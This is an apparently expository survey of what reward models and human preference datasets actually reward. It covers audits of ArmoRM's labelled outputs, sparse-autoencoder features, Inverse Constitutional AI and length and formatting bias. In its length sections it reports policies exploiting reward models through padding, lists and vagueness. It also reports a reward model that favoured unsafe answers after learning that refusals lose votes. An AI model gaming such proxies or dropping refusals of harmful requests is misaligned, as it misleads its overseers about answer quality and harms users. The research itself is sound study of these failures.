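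An example in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the page that accompanies the released model, gives some reason for doubt. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the three outputs with the largest coefficients are code complexity (0.199), HelpSteer verbosity (−0.109) and UltraFeedback instruction following (0.079). The output with the most weight on a vocabulary question was therefore trained on grades of code complexity. Presumably it responds to something in ordinary prose that helps to predict choices, but we can't tell what from its label. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, warns that treating ArmoRM's reward as a single fixed direction in the network would be misleading, because the gate changes the weights with each prompt.

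### An audit of the 19 outputs

*Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the outputs one at a time. It is a weak source because no one has peer-reviewed it and the site automatically rejected it under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. However, the author published the code, and the results are detailed enough to examine.

An output passes the test if it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred in at least 65% of pairs, by a meaningful and statistically significant margin. Only 1 of the 19 outputs passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of rater choices between chat answers, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2.

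This contrast is smaller than it looks. Three outputs beat chance on hh-rlhf besides the one the post's summary counts. They predicted between 57% and 61% of the choices, and random guessing on 800 pairs would rarely land more than 3.5 points from 50%. The post also seems to use a lower threshold for HelpSteer2, where it counts the verbosity output among the 18 that passed, although that output predicted only 57.8% of choices.

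Choices in hh-rlhf are also hard for any scorer to predict. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement between the dataset's raters at about 63%. If two raters who judge independently agree that often, even a scorer that always picked the majority choice would match an individual rater at most about 75% of the time. A pass mark of 65% is only about 10 points below that maximum.

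A more serious problem is that the test measures whether raters rewarded an attribute, which doesn't directly show whether the output labelled with it measures that attribute. In some hh-rlhf pairs raters chose the more helpful answer, and in others the less harmful one. When someone asks for help with something harmful, the preferred answer may be a short refusal, in which case a working helpfulness or verbosity output should favour the rejected answer. The audit used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, so harmlessness pairs may well dominate, which would explain why several outputs fell below 50%.

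The audit's most informative test uses HelpSteer2 pairs in which raters' grades differ by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on any other. An output that measures its labeled attribute should do well on the pairs for that attribute. The table shows how often each output gave the higher score to the answer that raters preferred or, in the last column, to the answer they graded higher on that attribute.

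| ArmoRM output | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, all-round comparison | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity output picked the more verbose answer 95% of the time, so its label is largely accurate. The complexity output also did well, but on only 35 pairs. The correctness output picked the more correct answer less than two-thirds of the time, even when raters saw a clear difference. This fits the general expectation that a scorer can detect length and detail more easily than truth. HelpSteer2 isn't a fully independent test, because ArmoRM learned these outputs from an older dataset with the same five attributes. If anything, that training should have helped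 the correctness output.

The outputs also overlap. Across the 1,600 hh-rlhf answers, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so a developer who raised the weight on correctness to get more accurate answers would mostly reward the same answers that score high on helpfulness. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, four other outputs did slightly better than the helpfulness output (71–72% against 67%), but with about 200 pairs, that gap could be noise.

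The post attributes the overlap to the frozen network beneath the final layer. The final layer's 19 sets of weights point in nearly independent directions, and the similarity between two sets explains only 28% of the variation in how strongly their scores correlate. So the scores probably correlate because the features they draw on are correlated. The post treats this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the network.

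Some of the audit's labels may be wrong. It reports results for outputs called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but ArmoRM's published list has no outputs with those names. The five in the table do appear on the list. Wrong labels wouldn't change how many outputs passed, but they could affect claims about a particular output. For instance, the audit's "safety" output scored the better solution higher in 81% of 447 mathematics pairs. Either it is a different output under the wrong name, or a score trained on safety is also affected by mathematical quality or by some difference in presentation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out one such difference in RewardBench, where the preferred mathematics answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones use another format.

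The label on an ArmoRM output is a guess about what the output measures until someone tests it on pairs of responses that differ in that quality and little else. The verbosity label passes such a test well, but the correctness label barely passes. The grades behind the correctness label also mix errors with omissions, so rewarding that output would not be the same as rewarding factual accuracy.

### Looking for the attributes in other reward models

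Because most reward models have no labelled outputs to audit, Huo and colleagues freeze a reward model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal representation of an answer. If the probe can predict a HelpSteer grade, the representation contains information about that grade in a form that a simple layer could use.

By this measure, training on preferences seems to teach models something about correctness. A probe separated correct from incorrect answers with 69.8% accuracy for the reward model that ArmoRM was built from, compared with 61.8% for Meta's Llama-3 chat model of the same size. For verbosity, accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 79.5%. The higher verbosity figures don't show that these models represent verbosity better than correctness, because a probe can score high by always giving the more common label. Several unrelated reward models had exactly the same accuracy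 on complexity, 90.9%, which suggests that their probes did this.

Correctness was harder for the probe to classify when Huo and colleagues added a middle grade for partially correct answers. For the reward model with the best average in the two-way tests, the probe's accuracy was 51.5% on correctness, compared with at least 59.6% on every other attribute. Distinguishing degrees of correctness matters most here, because many answers to real questions are partly correct.

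A probe shows that information is present, but the reward score may not depend on it. Huo and colleagues therefore also measure how close an answer's representation is to typical examples of each grade, and take closeness as a sign that the score relies on that attribute. The evidence for this is indirect. Using the method during policy training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, by 5.2 points, which suggests that the distances help show when to trust a score. Like HelpSteer's grades and ArmoRM's outputs, the distances cover only attributes that someone chose in advance. Finding out what else raters reward requires looking for features without naming them first.

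## What seven preference datasets reward

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the ways in which paired answers tend to differ in seven preference datasets, then tests which of those differences raters like. This method can find qualities that nobody named in advance. In four of the datasets, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, people chat with language models and pick the answer they like best. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. For PRISM and Community Alignment, raters were asked to start conversations about values. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection from the ArmoRM audit. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post, and the preferred comment is the one with at least twice as many upvotes. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, and the mixture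 of pairs behind Tulu 3, an open language model.

### How the method finds and names features

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, here 1,536, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embed both answers and subtract one list from the other. This mostly cancels what the answers share, such as their topic, and leaves a list that represents how they differ, although nobody could say what any one of its numbers means.

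A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, represents the difference with fewer numbers. Its input doesn't include which answer the rater chose. The first layer turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features and sets all but about four per pair to zero. The second layer reconstructs the original difference from the remaining features, which works well only if the features correspond to differences that recur throughout the dataset. A positive value means that answer A has more of the quality, a negative value means that answer B does, and zero means that the pair doesn't differ in this way.

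The autoencoder gives each feature a numerical value but no name. To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers with very high values and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer, if either, fits the description. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass this test. Only 4.9 pass when principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation, replaces the autoencoder.

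The last step brings in the choices. For each feature separately, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β · z + γ · ℓ )

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between A and B, and the regression fits α, β and γ. Including ℓ adjusts for length, as in OpenAI's analysis of Reddit summaries. Movva and colleagues then convert β into the change in win rate between pairs where B has more of the feature and pairs where A does, holding the length difference constant. Since they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of +36 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 68% of the time and the other about 32%.

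### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's *measurable preferences*, and call those that also predict the raters' choices its *expressed preferences*. If both answers in every pair assume secular values, or both assume traditional ones, you can't tell from the choices which values the raters prefer. A reward model trained on such pairs would give those values no weight, for the reason described earlier.

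The source of a dataset's answers strongly affects what the dataset can measure. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's answers come from 21 different models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to express diverse values and wrote four answers at a time. Those answers differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget travel, or practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM is therefore better suited to showing how raters feel about evasive answers, and Community Alignment to showing what kind of advice they want. A developer can check how a dataset's answers differ before paying for any labels.

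### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measure how well a predictor anticipates raters' choices by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the predictor gives "A preferred" a higher probability for a random pair where the rater chose A than for a random pair where the rater chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five of the datasets, the features average 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features recover on average 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

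Part of the gap may arise because the features describe only the answers, not the prompt. In a side test on HH-RLHF, a predictor using the full embeddings improved from 0.647 to 0.674 when it could also use how the answers related to the prompt. On most datasets the prompt made little difference, perhaps because an answer usually shows what the asker wanted.

Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method doesn't use these explanations. GPT-5 checked 5,000 of them against the roughly four features active in each pair. It found that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of those features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The check ignored direction, so a rater who enjoyed a discussion of AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". The result supports the claim that the features describe things raters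 notice, but it doesn't confirm whether each feature makes raters more or less likely to choose a response.

### Usefulness and context

Raters mostly reward answers that give the asker something to act on, and Community Alignment has the clearest examples.

| What the answer does | Dataset | Change in win rate | Share of pairs that differ in this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt | PRISM | +44 | 23% |
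| Answers directly with practical suggestions | Community Alignment | +36 | 24% |
| Gives concise, direct advice | Reddit | +31 | 19% |
| Emphasises actionable steps over mindset | Community Alignment | +17 | 15% |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | Reddit | +10 | 18% |
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | HH-RLHF | +7 | 24% |
| Makes the answer depend on the asker's preferences and circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 | 12% |
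| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | Community Alignment | −25 | 27% |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 | 13% |

These effects can't be added together, because each regression contains only one feature and an answer with actionable steps is usually also a direct one. The full description of the feature worth 36 points also says that the answer doesn't turn the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique, so raters may have been penalizing lectures as much as rewarding practical content. On Reddit, answers that offer encouragement instead of practical guidance gain 10 points, perhaps because someone who writes about a breakup, for example, wants sympathy more than a plan.

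The gain of only 1 point for answers that depend on the asker's circumstances doesn't show that raters are indifferent to context. An answer that recommends one hotel for tight budgets and another for generous ones doesn't fit the asker's situation any better than a plain recommendation would, because the asker still has to work out which hotel suits them.

The result on sustainability suggests that raters do care whether an answer fits the request. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rater preferred an answer suggesting a classic black tuxedo to one suggesting renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Three-quarters of the raters in Community Alignment describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism is the main explanation. In the examples they print, sustainability had little to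 do with the request. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to use the topic as a proxy for irrelevance and mark it down everywhere, including for people who ask about it.

Raters tend not to reward clarifying questions, even when the assistant needs to know more about the asker's situation. In HH-RLHF, answers that give advice straight away gain 7 points over those that ask clarifying questions, and in PRISM, answers lose 5 points for including a follow-up question. Raters who compare single answers see the delay a question causes, but probably not the better answer it might lead to.

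Completeness is harder to assess from these data, partly because adjusting for length removes some of the credit that complete answers deserve. The feature names are also imprecise. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gains 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" loses 10. The two features must respond to different things, but the difference isn't clear from their names. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat a name as a starting point and read the pairs behind it.

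### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting do well across the datasets, but many other features are rewarded in some datasets and penalised in others. Since each dataset has its own list of features, Movva and colleagues picked twelve general ones and had an LLM judge mark which answer showed more of each in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favour an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM that tone has the largest negative effect of the twelve features. A critical stance that stresses harms does well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

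The original feature lists contain similar reversals. Giving a definitive answer adds 8 points on Reddit, but asserting definitive opinions subtracts 8 points in PRISM, where many conversations concern abortion or religion. PRISM raters also dislike it when the assistant declines to express any view on a controversial topic (−14). They seem to want the assistant to discuss the topic without taking sides too firmly.

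Reversals like these can occur even when raters have the same tastes. The same person might enjoy a joke under a Reddit post and resent it in reply to a medical question. The rejected alternatives also differ, and a rater might prefer a joke to a dull comment but not to a careful explanation. A reward model that is given the prompt could in principle learn when each preference applies. But developers often mix datasets, and if the model can't distinguish the situations from the mixed data, conflicting preferences may cancel out or combine in unintended ways.

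The most consequential conflict between the datasets is over refusals. In HH-RLHF, answers that go along with a violent or illegal request lose 14 points to answers that refuse. In PKU-SafeRLHF, answers that fulfill a harmful request lose 34. On LMArena, answers that refuse lose 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values and found that the refusing answers were usually right to refuse, while the winning answers often contained toxic or sexual material. Even after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, answers that avoided sexual descriptions still lost 14 points on LMArena.

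To test whether these votes affect a reward model, the researchers trained one on LMArena data and others on the same data with labels reversed on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test set introduced above. Guessing would score 25%, so the model systematically favoured unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy to 46.2%, while scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

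This test is stronger evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the labels and observed the result. It shows that a harmful preference can come from only a few pairs. But reversing a label replaces the voter's judgment with the researchers', and could just as easily remove a preference that voters were right to have. Relabelling also changed the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by the same votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

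### Raters who disagree about lists

Even within one dataset, an average can hide disagreement among raters. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each rater. They assume these effects follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ, where a larger τ means more disagreement.

Raters in this dataset disagree most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists. On average, paragraphs lower an answer's win rate by 48 points, but the individual effects vary widely (mean −0.37, standard deviation 0.42), and the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Raters agree more about direct, practical answers (mean +0.39, standard deviation 0.22), which roughly 96% of them prefer.

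A single score can't satisfy both the raters who prefer lists and those who don't, and policy training tends to produce the format the majority prefers. A developer can instead learn each rater's preference. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the paragraph feature, using up to 16 conversations per person, and AUC for predicting that person's other choices rose by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer adapt the format to each user without also adapting to other preferences, such as political views.

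### What the regressions leave out

The effects on win rate are all correlations, so Movva and colleagues can't tell whether raters chose an answer for a particular feature or for something else that usually comes with it. They point out that a reward model can learn the feature either way, so even an accidental correlation matters for training.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because they expected correctness to dominate the choices there and doubted that text embeddings would capture it. An embedding of "the treaty dates from 1921" is probably close to one of "the treaty dates from 1919". The absence of a correctness feature from the lists is therefore not evidence that raters ignore errors, and readers cannot use the effects above to work out how many errors an actionable answer could contain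 and still be preferred.

A reward model trained on these datasets may also rely on different features from those the regressions find. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the reward model itself by placing an autoencoder inside it. The reward is then a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, so a developer can read each feature's weight. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as calculations and programming, and another as ethical considerations. These descriptions refer mainly to subject matter, so a positive weight on mathematical content doesn't necessarily mean that the model rewards correct mathematics.

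### Asking a language model for the reasons

A more direct approach is to show a language model the raters' choices and ask it to explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model judges answers by it. Here, a model is given each pair of answers with the rater's choice and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer, the other or neither, and the researchers keep the principles whose votes best match the raters' choices.

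To validate the list, the researchers gave it to an LLM judge and counted how many of the original choices the judge reproduced. Because the judge may already share the raters' preferences, they also reversed every choice in AlpacaEval's human comparisons. On unseen pairs, the judge agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without a list and 61% with a list learned from other reversed pairs, so the principles added information the judge didn't already have.

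On larger datasets, this method finds some of the same reversals as Movva and colleagues. A principle that favours neutrality over information matches 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A principle that favours vague, general answers matches 26% in PRISM and 27% in Chatbot Arena, so raters in both datasets choose the more specific answer nearly three times out of four. Findeis and colleagues warn that the original raters may never have used these principles and that several lists of principles could explain the same choices equally well.

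Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles were also more general, such as one favoring answers that address the request "with creativity and clarity", and none captured the LMArena penalty on refusals. However, when a single regression on PKU-SafeRLHF included both sets, eight principles but only four features remained significant.

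A list of principles also doesn't settle what happens when two of them conflict, such as when one favours the more accurate answer and another the more complete one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same principles, an LLM judge that could weigh them freely and a simple majority vote. The two agreed on only 73% of pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of held-out choices and the vote 60.7%. Rewriting the principles to be broader and less ambiguous raised agreement to 78% and nearly closed the gap in accuracy. But when two models both considered a principle relevant, they still disagreed on which answer it favoured in more than a quarter of cases.

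Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, look for a short list that covers nearly everything. GPT-4o read 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena with the winner marked and named the preferences that could explain each choice. This produced 4,469 different preferences, which the researchers merged into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These are the most common, and a choice can have several:

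| Category | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |

Unlike Movva and colleagues, they kept technical questions, so accuracy could appear as a reason for a preference. Thoroughness still appeared more often than accuracy in GPT-4o's explanations. This fits the idea that raters reward completeness as well as correctness, but GPT-4o was given the choices before explaining them, and a difference in detail is easier to spot than a wrong fact. Preferences also vary by topic, with accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness mattering most in computer science, and engagement, innovation and humour mattering more in the arts.

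The 21 categories cover over 89% of the 4,469 preferences that GPT-4o named. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as capturing over 89% of the variation in people's preferences, but it doesn't mean that the categories predict 89% of choices. In a separate check, 50 people read pairs from the dataset and selected reasons why the winner might have won. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Like GPT-4o, they were guessing at someone else's motives.

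### Telling raters the asker's situation

All of these methods take the raters' choices as given, but raters might choose differently if they knew more about the person asking. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" differs between a healthy adult and someone with high blood pressure, and a rater who doesn't know which of them is asking has to guess or judge by something else.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, supplied information that prompts lacked. They examined 3,580 prompts from five datasets and classified 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential details. For the 1,881 prompts that three language models all judged to need more context, they generated follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Human raters then compared answers from three pairs of models when neither the models nor the raters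 knew the asker's situation, when only the raters knew it, and when both did. Three raters judged each of 100 examples per model pair under each condition, for 2,700 ratings in total.

The table gives the share of examples that each model won by majority vote, with the rest ending in ties.

| Models compared | Nobody knows the situation | Only raters know it | Models and raters know it |
|---|---|---|---|
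| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

Telling only the raters about the asker's situation never changed which model won. When the models also wrote their answers for that situation, the winner changed for two of the three pairs. The raters were then judging new answers, so these reversals show that some models adapt better than others, not that raters changed their minds about the same text. With LLM judges, telling only the judges reversed the winner for all three pairs. Each human result is based on fewer than 100 examples, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

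Agreement among human raters also rose by 3 to 9 points when they were given context, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the written justifications of human raters and LLM judges by whether they cited surface qualities, such as style, tone and length, or content, such as relevance, correctness and completeness. With context, the share citing surface qualities fell by 5 to 7 points.

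Some of that shift may come from the procedure. Raters who knew the asker's situation had to check whether each answer met every stated need before choosing, while the others went straight to an overall preference. A checklist would probably draw attention to content even if the situation were made up. Under either explanation, the remedy is to tell raters what the asker needs and have them check for it before they choose.

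## Length and formatting as stand-ins for a thorough answer

A reward model that has learned length as a proxy for completeness raises an answer's score for added text even when the text doesn't improve the answer. For example, it scores an answer about renewing a passport higher if the answer adds the fee and the waiting time, which are useful, but also if it adds a paragraph on why passports matter, which only makes it longer.

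### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, measured this in early open models. They trained reward models on three datasets and used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against each one. WebGPT contains raters' choices between answers to open-ended questions, and Stack ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers, so no raters were involved.

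To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The last row of the table gives the part of the reward gain that was not due to length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
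| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Some of the added length may have brought in useful facts, as it did in the Reddit summaries. On Stack, answers were already near the maximum length, so there was less to gain from lengthening them.

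The reward models relied on length more than the labels justified. WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, yet its reward model has the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the rater had preferred it. Most of what made raters prefer an answer was apparently too hard for the model to learn, so it relied on length instead.

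The team then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which peaked at a target of 120 to 200 tokens, depending on the dataset. Prompted OpenAI models, standing in for raters, preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on real reward models won about 58%, 58% and 63%. In direct comparisons with those policies, the length-only policies won 48%, 43% and 48%. The simulated raters may favour long answers, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would choose.

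Length can't be the whole explanation even here. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, the answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won just 48% of comparisons with the starting policy on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways, and the researchers suggest that answers of the right length are often more informative.

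Changes to PPO only partly limited the growth in answer length. The team tried a stronger drift penalty, a penalty on length, skipping very long answers and rescaling the rewards. Answers still grew in every run that trained successfully. But with rescaled rewards, the WebGPT policy averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy, so the standard policy's extra 100 tokens added almost nothing to its win rate.

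Changing the training pairs worked better on some datasets. One fix removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted 52.6% of choices, little better than guessing. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with it averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Another fix added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the question above a preferred answer to a different question. This cut the correlation between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the resulting policies beat the standard one only on Stack.

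Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, estimated how much a small language model can learn about people's choices from length alone. For Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the full texts provided 0.117 bits and the difference in length provided 0.066 bits. The texts added 0.069 bits beyond what length provided, so length explained only part of the choices. When the team dropped every pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, a policy trained with DPO wrote 57 words on average instead of 109, and its accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.11%. They didn't test whether the shorter answers left out anything people needed.

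### What length control keeps and removes

One objection is that longer answers are often more complete. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. They varied each and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with its own ordinary ones.

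Repeating the same answer three times added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Answers written to a prompt asking for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects beat ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. So this judge rewarded additional content, at least when the padding was obvious. But information mass is only a rough measure of completeness. It is based on conditional entropy, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and irrelevant or false sentences can also be hard to predict.

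Regression and matching are the two common ways to remove the effect of length from such comparisons. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses regression, as does OpenAI's adjustment for the Reddit summaries. Hu and colleagues match each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In their tests, policies trained with DPO beat their starting versions with or without length matching, but by a smaller margin with it.

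Suppose that in the passport example one model explains the form and the photo in 60 words, and another also covers the fee and the waiting time and uses 120. Matching compares each answer with a reference of the same length. If each is as good as its reference, both models score 50%, although the second would help the asker more. Length control therefore removes the benefit of additional facts along with the advantage of padding. The score still reflects differences in accuracy, relevance, clarity and information per word.

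That makes it useful for checking whether training improved anything besides length. It would be a poor training target, because a policy would get no credit for adding the fee.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests which features a scorer responds to by changing one feature of an answer at a time. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, so any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

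They did this for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Paid participants judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions concerned language-processing research. The table shows how often the majority of people chose the version with more of the feature, and how often four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs did.

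| Feature | What the altered answer has more of | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | General claims in place of specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the asker | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

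People rejected the longer version two times out of three, which seems to contradict the idea that raters like thorough answers. The instructions probably explain the difference. Hu and colleagues asked for more coverage, while Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer but "change \*nothing\* else", which encourages padding. The longer version still adds some content. In the printed example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to mention jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which someone might find useful, but it also becomes much harder to read.

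The reward models' scores for lists largely matched people's preferences. This suggests that the models are mostly right to score structured answers higher, although the test used short questions, which may suit lists better than long arguments do.

The reward models made a different kind of error with jargon. They chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, but still more than twice as often as people did. They also disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. For sycophancy, the overall rates were similar, but the reward models and people still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, so a reward model can favour a feature about as often as people do without favouring it in the same cases.

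The rewrites don't isolate each feature perfectly. In the printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". A reward model that gives lists higher scores could favor the vague answer for its format alone.

### Tracing the bias and retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

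The training pairs explain some of the biases better than others. Raters chose responses with lists often enough for a reward model to learn to favour them. But length and vagueness correlated with choices in the training pairs about as much as they did with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, so a simple count doesn't explain why the reward models favour either. The models may have learned these preferences from combinations of features, which counting one feature at a time misses.

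To correct the biases, the team made *counterfactual pairs*. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

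| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models scored the longer answer higher less often, but there is no good evidence that they got better at distinguishing cases where the longer answer was better. Results for structure got slightly worse, if anything. One would expect this because the feature is always in the losing answer of a training pair, so the reward model learns to mark it down everywhere, including where people want it. Pairs in which the longer answer wins when it adds a needed fact and loses when it adds nothing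 would teach the distinction more directly.

Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. A single round of training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. It lowered the rate for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2% and the average RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

### Lists, bold text and a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed formatting such as bold text from answers and compared how often scorers chose each version. GPT-4 chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs, the version with emojis in 86.8% and the version with lists in 75.8%. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 labelled outputs, had almost no preference for lists (50.5%) but chose bold text 98% of the time.

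Correcting one bias can make another worse. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, chose lists 68.5% of the time. OffsetBias, a version that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, chose them 84% of the time because the retraining did not target formatting.

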